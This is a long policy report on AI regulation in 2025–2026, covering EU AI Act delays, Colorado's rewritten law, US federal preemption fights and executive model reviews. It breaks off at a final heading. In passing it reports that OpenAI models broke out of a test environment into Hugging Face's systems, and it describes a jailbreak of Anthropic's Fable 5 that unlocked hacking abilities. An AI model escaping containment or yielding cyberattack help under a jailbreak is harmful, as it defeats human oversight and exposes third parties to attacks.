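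On July 3, 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause on the AI Act's high-risk duties, due in 2026, and its duties on general-purpose models, due the next month. The Commission refused the next day. It published the code of practice the following week, and Mistral signed it.

### The digital omnibus

Four months later the Commission proposed a delay after all. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, came out in November 2025. It tied the start of the high-risk duties to the technical standards that companies would use to comply, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

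Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* shows that these are the latest dates the proposal allowed. Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan and harder for anyone to prolong the delay by being slow with the standards, but the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready in early 2027.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
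|---|---|---|
| Eight banned uses of AI | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine model developers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
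| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists scoring exams and robot-assisted surgery as high-risk uses, along with hiring and lending. Protections for people in all of these uses will now take effect 12 or 16 months later than planned.

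The final regulation also changed duties that it did not postpone. Employers must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission must add comparable AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger people. Mid-sized firms received some of the concessions previously reserved for small ones, including lower caps on fines.

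The regulation also made some rules stricter. It added the ban on "nudification" apps and gave the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The office can order access to such a system, inspect the company's premises, and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily revenue for each day the company fails to comply.

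### Did the duties on frontier models keep their timetable?

The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule on August 2, 2025, and the omnibus did not change that date. For the first year the Commission could not investigate or fine developers (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026), as the original Act had provided. The enforcement powers took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

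The Commission used its powers within weeks. On August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent model developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and followed a series of security incidents at leading labs. In one of these, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had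 been and what they had changed in response.

It is less clear how much the duties constrain developers. The Act gives models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, though labs replace their models so quickly that few important ones will benefit for long. The small enforcement staff is a bigger weakness. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when its powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups complain that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

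A law can take effect on schedule and still depend on the regulated company to disclose what went wrong. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

### Why the EU delayed the high-risk duties

The omnibus regulation attributes the delay to missing technical standards and the late setup of national authorities. Under the Act, a company that follows an official technical standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, so companies would have had to guess how to measure, for example, whether a hiring tool's training data were good enough. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which contact point would handle supervision, though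 they were due to do so by August 2025, according to a parliamentary briefing that 高 cites.

This explanation fits the pattern of the delay better than any other. General-purpose models had a finished code of practice and a single enforcer in Brussels, and their duties started on time, whereas the duties for high-risk systems, which had neither, were postponed. In June 2025 Virkkunen had already raised the possibility of postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready, so the November proposal was not a complete reversal.

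However, the Commission is partly responsible for the delay. The Act let it write its own "common specifications" if the standards were late, and the regulation that postponed the rules lists the delay of these specifications as another reason. Company experts also sit on the committees that draft the standards, so the standards' lateness is not entirely separate from industry's wishes. Missing standards also do not explain why the EU weakened the duty to train staff, which needed no standard.

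Worries about competitiveness explain those extra changes better. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Officials likewise presented the omnibus as simplification and relief from burdens. Yet Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo, a law professor, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the argument over those demands. If Raposo is right, companies will have the same complaints in 2027.

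American pressure is the weakest of the explanations for the delay. President Trump threatened tariffs over European digital rules in 2025, and his administration opposed the code of practice. But the rules for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies, stayed on schedule. If the Commission had been giving in to Washington, it would more likely have delayed those rules first. American objections may still have made officials more lenient during the first year of supervision, but that is hard to check from outside the Commission.

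The chief executives had asked for a two-year delay to both sets of duties and got 12 to 16 months on one. This mostly helped companies that put AI into products or use it in their business, such as the manufacturers and banks that had signed the letter, rather than the labs. Mistral also signed, but got no delay to the duties on its own models. Companies seem to have succeeded where officials already had a practical reason to delay.

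### Colorado: retreat or repair?

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, including simple programs. It was not aimed at frontier AI and had no compute threshold or provisions on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. This report includes it because its subject was close to that of the EU's postponed rules, and lawmakers went further in undoing it.

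The law required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by an AI system. Companies also had to assess each system's impact every year. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 with reservations and asked lawmakers to improve it before it took effect. They failed to agree on a fix in 2025 and postponed the law. Technology companies warned that firms would avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Then xAI sued, and on May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The original law never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

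The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. Companies must tell people when they use such a tool and explain unfavorable decisions to them. A person can correct wrong data and, in some cases, ask a human to review the decision. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

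Law firms that advise businesses disagree about how to describe the change. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes a "narrower and more practical framework", which supports calling the change a repair. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) stresses that the duty to prevent discrimination is gone. The privacy group EPIC is more critical, objecting that many of the industries likely to use these tools are exempt and that individuals cannot sue.

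Not all of that is a loss. The 2024 law did not let individuals sue either, and left enforcement to the attorney general. The new law is broader in one respect, because it removes exemptions for some federally regulated firms, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). It is also easier to follow, since a company can know whether it sent a notice but may not know whether it took reasonable care.

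Still, the central change is better described as a retreat. The old law required a company to look for discrimination before its tool harmed anyone. Under the new one, a rejected applicant gets an explanation and may challenge the decision, but someone treated unfairly by a biased tool often cannot see the bias from a single case. Detecting it takes data on many applicants, which the company has and the applicant does not. Ordinary civil rights law still forbids the discrimination, but it relies on someone finding it. Legislators could have fully repaired the old law by keeping a narrower duty to test for bias and clarifying what counts as reasonable care.

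Colorado's first postponement was for only five months, and opponents used the time to replace the law. The EU's high-risk duties are almost a year away, which leaves time for another amendment. For now the Commission is preparing to apply them, and it is taking comments until January 15, 2027, on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must complete from December 2, 2027.

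## Repealing and overriding: US federal policy and the states

President Trump needed only a signature to end Executive Order 14110, the main federal measure on frontier AI in the United States, whereas Colorado and the EU had to pass new legislation to change their AI laws. His administration then dropped a Biden rule on exports of AI chips and tried to override the AI laws that states had begun to pass.

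### What the 2023 order asked of developers

President Biden's executive order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave federal agencies dozens of tasks on subjects such as watermarking and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Its main demand on frontier developers was for information. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs build weapons or by evading human control.

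Developers had to tell the government about any current or planned training run, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or sabotage. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Until federal guidance on testing existed, this requirement covered any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself.

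The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would reach the 10^26 threshold in less than 12 days. These provisions did not let the government stop a training run or a release, even if a company reported alarming test results.

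The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which the law firm Covington (2023) describes as a Korean War-era statute. The act lets the president, among other things, collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defense. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security said that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were available, reliable and secure.

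The bureau sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed requiring quarterly reports. Companies would have reported their plans for the next six months and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

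### The campaign against the order

Critics first objected to the order's legal basis. In January 2024, days before the first deadlines, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking the use of emergency powers to make companies disclose their AI projects, according to a Politico report excerpted in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). The next month, a coalition of state attorneys general complained that the order centralized control over AI without authorization from Congress, Shaw (2024) reported for Fox News in *State AGs warn Biden AI order could centralize control over tech*.

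The complaint had some merit. Commerce routinely uses the same statute to survey industries about matters such as employment and supply chains, but requiring quarterly reports on safety tests for as long as a company kept training large models was closer to permanent supervision, which Congress had never voted for. The repeal ended the dispute before a court settled it.

Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order created complex burdens for "small businesses and innovators". That described the reporting duty poorly, since Commerce expected it to cover only large companies. Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz criticized attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" and said his firm would oppose candidates who wanted to hold back American technology.

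In the summer of 2024 the Republican Party promised in its election platform to repeal the order, which it called "dangerous" (Defense One, 2024). The party objected that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The complaint about ideology fits the order's civil rights provisions much better than its reporting rules for training runs, but both were in one document, so a president who wanted to cancel one could easily cancel both. A poll by the pro-regulation AI Policy Institute, reported in the same TIME article, found that 75 percent of Republicans, and the same share of Democrats, preferred a careful approach to AI over a race to be first.

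### What the repeal ended and what survived

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, along with many other Biden actions, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This ended the reporting duty. The loss was small at first because nearly every model in use fell below the threshold, but Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI lists as crossing it, came out the next month.

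Repealing an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a second order telling officials to find and review every policy, regulation and other action that had followed from Biden's, Fortune (2025) reported. Some were full regulations and therefore hard to undo, such as one mentioned by Defense One that applied nondiscrimination requirements in health programs to AI. Guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI was easier to change, and Wiley expected the administration to revisit it. Trump initially left in place two other Biden orders, on data centers and cybersecurity.

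The order's compute threshold of 10^26 also survived, because California and New York used the same figure in their laws. Some of the order's tasks returned in another that Trump signed in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The most important survivor was the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025, in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick said officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". But the center kept much of the institute's work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests of their models. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, Chris MacKenzie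 called this a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

That is mostly right, but CAISI's instructions were narrower than Biden's 2023 order. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the instructions omitted self-replication, which the order had listed. They mentioned covert, malicious behavior only in connection with foreign adversaries' AI systems. CAISI was also given the new job of defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Above all, it depended on the labs' consent, whereas Biden's order let the government demand their test results.

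### The diffusion rule

A week before Trump took office, the Biden administration announced another measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It was an export regulation on advanced chips and model weights. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains how it divided the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom | Almost no restrictions |
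| 2 | Most other countries | Capped, with higher caps for providers that met security standards or countries that made a deal with Washington |
| 3 | Countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia | Prohibited |

American companies allowed to exceed the middle tier's caps had to keep 75 percent of their AI computing power in the top tier. The rule also introduced the first US export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. Nobody could send the weights of models above a compute threshold to embargoed countries. In other countries, only companies based in the top tier could store those weights, and only in data centers that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting. Open models were exempt.

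The diffusion rule was largely about keeping the US ahead of China, but its controls on model weights also mattered for safety, because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards and use it without the developer watching. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect their weights but lets them choose the protections, whereas the diffusion rule would have let the government choose them for weights stored abroad.

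Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, immediately attacked the rule, calling it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret" in a statement quoted by heise's *New export restrictions*. It also praised the first Trump administration for laying the foundation of American strength in AI. Two semiconductor trade groups wrote to Biden, according to Virtualization Review (2025). Heise describes another letter, from an association that includes the main cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, warning that further restrictions could disrupt supply chains and scare off partners.

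Governments outside the top tier were also unhappy (Dangor, 2025, *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return*). NATO alone has 31 members besides the United States, so a list of 18 countries had to leave out many treaty allies. In April seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would push countries toward cheap Chinese substitutes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) on May 13, two days before companies had to comply with the rule. Legally, an agency must issue a new regulation to cancel an existing one, and the bureau promised to publish one along with a replacement rule. In the meantime, it told its officials not to enforce the existing rule, which gave companies relief before either was published.

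The bureau said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Nvidia had made the first complaint and foreign governments the second, so it is hard to know which carried more weight. The administration opposed Biden's AI policies in general and may not have needed much persuading. It did not give up on export controls, and the same day it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips. Jenner & Block advised clients not to read the repeal as a general loosening of export controls.

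### The patchwork argument

With the 2023 order gone, most new American rules for AI developers came from the states, and companies and their allies in Washington wanted Congress to preempt these rules. They usually argued that the states were creating a patchwork. Trump's later order on state laws, quoted in a Justice Department memo, says that state-by-state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and that this makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

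This argument is based on a real problem. A lab trains a model once and releases it across the whole country, and it will not build a separate version for each state. If one large state banned a model's release, the ban could also keep the model from people in other states, who have no vote there. Even compatible laws add compliance costs when each has its own forms, definitions and regulator.

The argument is weaker for the frontier laws that passed. Their revenue thresholds spare start-ups the main duties, and New York copied much of California's text, so there is less variety than one might expect from 50 states. Where the two laws differ, a company can usually satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. Reporting every serious incident within New York's 72 hours, for example, also meets California's 15-day deadline, although emergencies need faster action in both states.

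Laws about uses of AI are a better example of a patchwork. Colorado's original law applied to ordinary employers and lenders, who could have faced a different definition of a high-risk system, and different assessments, in every state where they did business.

Inconsistent state rules are a much better reason to have one national rule than to have none. The law firm Baker Botts summarizes the order's premise as a comparison between the patchwork of state rules and a minimally burdensome national standard. But Congress had not enacted such a standard when Trump signed the order, so the choice was between state rules and almost no binding rules on frontier safety.

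### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending package, the "Big Beautiful Bill". Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance, but a budget bill needs only 50 if its provisions directly affect the budget. A ban on state laws does not directly affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote it as a condition on federal funds, which states could receive only if they agreed not to regulate AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

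On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That margin overstates the opposition, because the vote came after a compromise had fallen apart in what TIME's *How Trump’s Bid to Crush State AI Laws Splits His Own Party* calls "last-hour jockeying", and Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. The vote does show that the moratorium's supporters could not find 50 senators, even though their party controlled the chamber.

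Many of the opponents were Republicans. Arkansas's attorney general, Tim Griffin, told TIME that he understood the worry about killing "the goose that laid the golden egg", but that "we also need to make sure the goose doesn't attack us". State officials also had their own reason to oppose a moratorium, because it would have taken power away from them. It would have covered far more than laws on frontier models, including state laws on deepfakes and children's use of chatbots.

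In November the moratorium's backers tried again, this time by adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, raised the idea. Republican governors objected. Ron DeSantis of Florida called it "an insult to voters", and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas told Congress to drop the plan and protect children (Fortune, 2025). TIME reports that the moratorium was very unpopular even among Trump's voters, and negotiators left it out.

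### The order of December 2025

Trump then tried to override state AI laws by executive order, after Congress had refused to do so by law. Some of his supporters tried to narrow the order before he signed it. Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025) describes two alternative drafts that populist conservatives sent to the White House that week. They did so because they and some Republican governors saw the official draft as a giveaway to AI companies at the expense of states' rights. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the industry's political influence, condemned the order for similar reasons.

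An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the one Trump signed on December 11 uses federal agencies to pressure the states. The agencies it directs to act include the Justice and Commerce departments, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). The order has three main parts.

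The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and did so on January 9, 2026. One of its grounds is that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that harder to argue in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states.

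The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, and restrict broadband funding for the states that keep them. Billions of dollars are at stake, according to S&P Global. Cruz had proposed a similar funding condition, but Congress voted to remove it. A state that lost money could argue in court that only Congress can attach such a condition.

Finally, the order required presidential advisers to draft a proposal for a uniform federal law, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). This was the order's most important provision, because only a statute can reliably override state laws.

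### What agencies and courts have done since

The Justice Department's first target was Colorado, whose law against algorithmic discrimination was the only one the December order had singled out. On April 24, 2026, the department joined xAI's suit against the state. Its civil rights chief, Harmeet Dhillon, said that laws requiring AI companies to adopt "woke DEI ideology" were illegal, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Colorado law exempted systems used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department claimed that this exemption permitted unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires.

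Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided on a request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The magistrate judge's order of April 27, which blocked enforcement, therefore appears to reflect that agreement rather than a ruling on whether the law was constitutional. Less than three weeks later, the governor signed a replacement law without the duty to prevent discrimination. The federal government got most of what it wanted without winning the case, but Colorado's legislature had already been trying to revise the law for a year, so the suit may only have sped up the change.

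Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban violated free speech. The Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

The judge refused twice to block the ban, on July 31 and September 4, and xAI appealed. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the second refusal rested mainly on the company's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* adds that the judge found the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". These findings don't settle whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

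These cases are weak evidence of how a frontier safety law would fare in court. The arguments about diversity exemptions would not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not mention discrimination. Those laws could face a free-speech challenge because they make companies publish statements about their own models, but neither lawsuit raised that question. The interstate commerce claim would be the most natural one to bring against either law.

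### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a unified federal approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. Two bipartisan drafts came closest to a bargain in which the states would lose power and developers would accept federal duties.

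Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first draft on June 4. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law. This would protect them from the kind of repeal that ended Biden's order.

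The table compares the drafts with the earlier attempts.

| Attempt | Effect on the states | Duties for developers in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year ban on AI regulation, later a funding condition | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and the threat of losing broadband money | None | In force |
| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year bar on laws about developing models | Risk disclosure and audits twice a year | Not enacted |
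| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | Duty of care, with federal power to block unsafe models | Not enacted |

In 2025, backers of preemption offered the states nothing in return. A year later, the House draft provided for audits twice as often as Illinois requires, and the Senate draft, as Stan described it, included the power to block models, which no state has. The House draft was also narrower than the moratorium, but read literally, its bar on state laws about developing models would mainly affect the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which regulate developers. It would leave in place many state rules about how people use AI.

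House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, even though Trahan helped write it. Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, and a safety group criticized it. The value of the bargain depends on whether the federal duties would really replace the state ones. Two audits a year would improve on one only if the auditors are independent and someone acts on their findings.

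### Why the order fell and the state laws stood

Biden had used an executive order because Congress had not passed a law, so the next president could end the reporting duty in a day. TIME counted more than 80 AI bills in Congress in mid-2024 but thought none was likely to pass soon. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order, told the magazine that federal legislation would make AI policy more stable.

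The same difficulty of passing laws then protected state AI laws. To preempt them, the industry's allies needed a House majority, usually 60 Senate votes, and the president's signature, while opponents had to block them at only one of these steps. Preemption failed twice in 2025, even though Trump wanted it and Republicans controlled both chambers throughout the year. Companies had wanted both the repeal and preemption, but got only the repeal, which did not require Congress.

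State laws are still not secure. Colorado replaced its law, and New York's governor had most of the RAISE Act rewritten, though no federal statute required either change. Lawsuits and funding threats can also discourage legislatures from acting, and there is no record of the bills that nobody introduces as a result. If Congress passes a preemption law, it will be as hard to repeal as it was to pass, even if the federal duties that came with it turn out to be weak. The House draft's three-year limit would reduce this risk, because the states would get their powers back unless Congress voted again.

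## Oversight without a statute: the US model reviews of 2026

By the end of 2025 the Trump administration had repealed Biden's reporting requirement for frontier developers and was trying to override state AI laws. By June 2026 its officials were individually approving the companies that could use a new OpenAI model. Congress had not given them this power. They gained it in under three months through an executive order that stated it did not create a licensing requirement, a letter under export control law, and a request that OpenAI agreed to.

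### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

The change began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organizations in April 2026, to use in securing their software, under a program called Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, but officials soon had a say in who else got access. In May, Fortune (2026) described "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for that one model.

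The White House also considered a general procedure for reviewing models before release. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* discussed reports of a planned working group of technology executives and officials that would look at ways to do this. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", a comparison with the US agency that approves medicines.

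The draft order that followed was much milder. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes it as mostly about the government's own cyber defenses. The draft's section on developers set up a voluntary procedure in which a lab could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and could give the government access up to 90 days before release. The drafters expected critics to call this licensing and added a clause denying it.

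Trump was to sign the order on May 21 in front of leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on planes. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar until March, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and help China. Elon Musk reportedly lobbied against the order too. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

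Trump was also hearing from people who wanted more oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had asked him to make testing mandatory.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the cancellation would backfire on the people who wanted it. They argued that the government would still intervene when a model frightened it, but through private channels and on terms it set case by case. They accepted that a 90-day window had a real drawback, because a lab that took part would release its model later than one that didn't. They were also unsure whether CAISI, the government's testing center, had the resources to review every model that might be waiting in that window.

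### The order of June 2

Trump signed the order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main difference was that the government's access lasted up to 30 days instead of 90. Sacks dropped his opposition after this change, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

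The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency. The director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" using classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose.

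Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, though news reports often described the period as a wait before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long these partners can have a model before the public gets it. It also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered. A developer that followed the procedure could therefore wait much longer than a month to release a model publicly.

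The new order covered only cyberattacks, whereas Biden's also required developers to share tests on biological weapons and self-copying. But the new order gave the government its own test instead of relying on what developers reported. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers this a sturdier basis for reviewing models. It was less clear whether the agencies could do the work. The Brennan Center notes that the federal cybersecurity agency, one of three in charge of setting up the tests, had lost a third of its staff.

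### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off both models for every foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company turned the models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality.

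The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, had found one for Fable 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks claimed the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full abilities.

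Anthropic answered that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. The government's public account was much less specific, and its letter had not described the security concern in any detail.

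The legal basis was also shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs a license to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, but a chatbot user sees only the model's answers, never its weights. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk.

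Rozenshtein found the legal theory more plausible, because answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might themselves count as controlled technology, but he doubted that this could justify a ban on all foreign use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The Biden rule on chips and model weights would have given Commerce a firmer basis, at least for the weights, but Trump's Commerce Department had dropped it in May 2025.

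Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

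### OpenAI's limited launch

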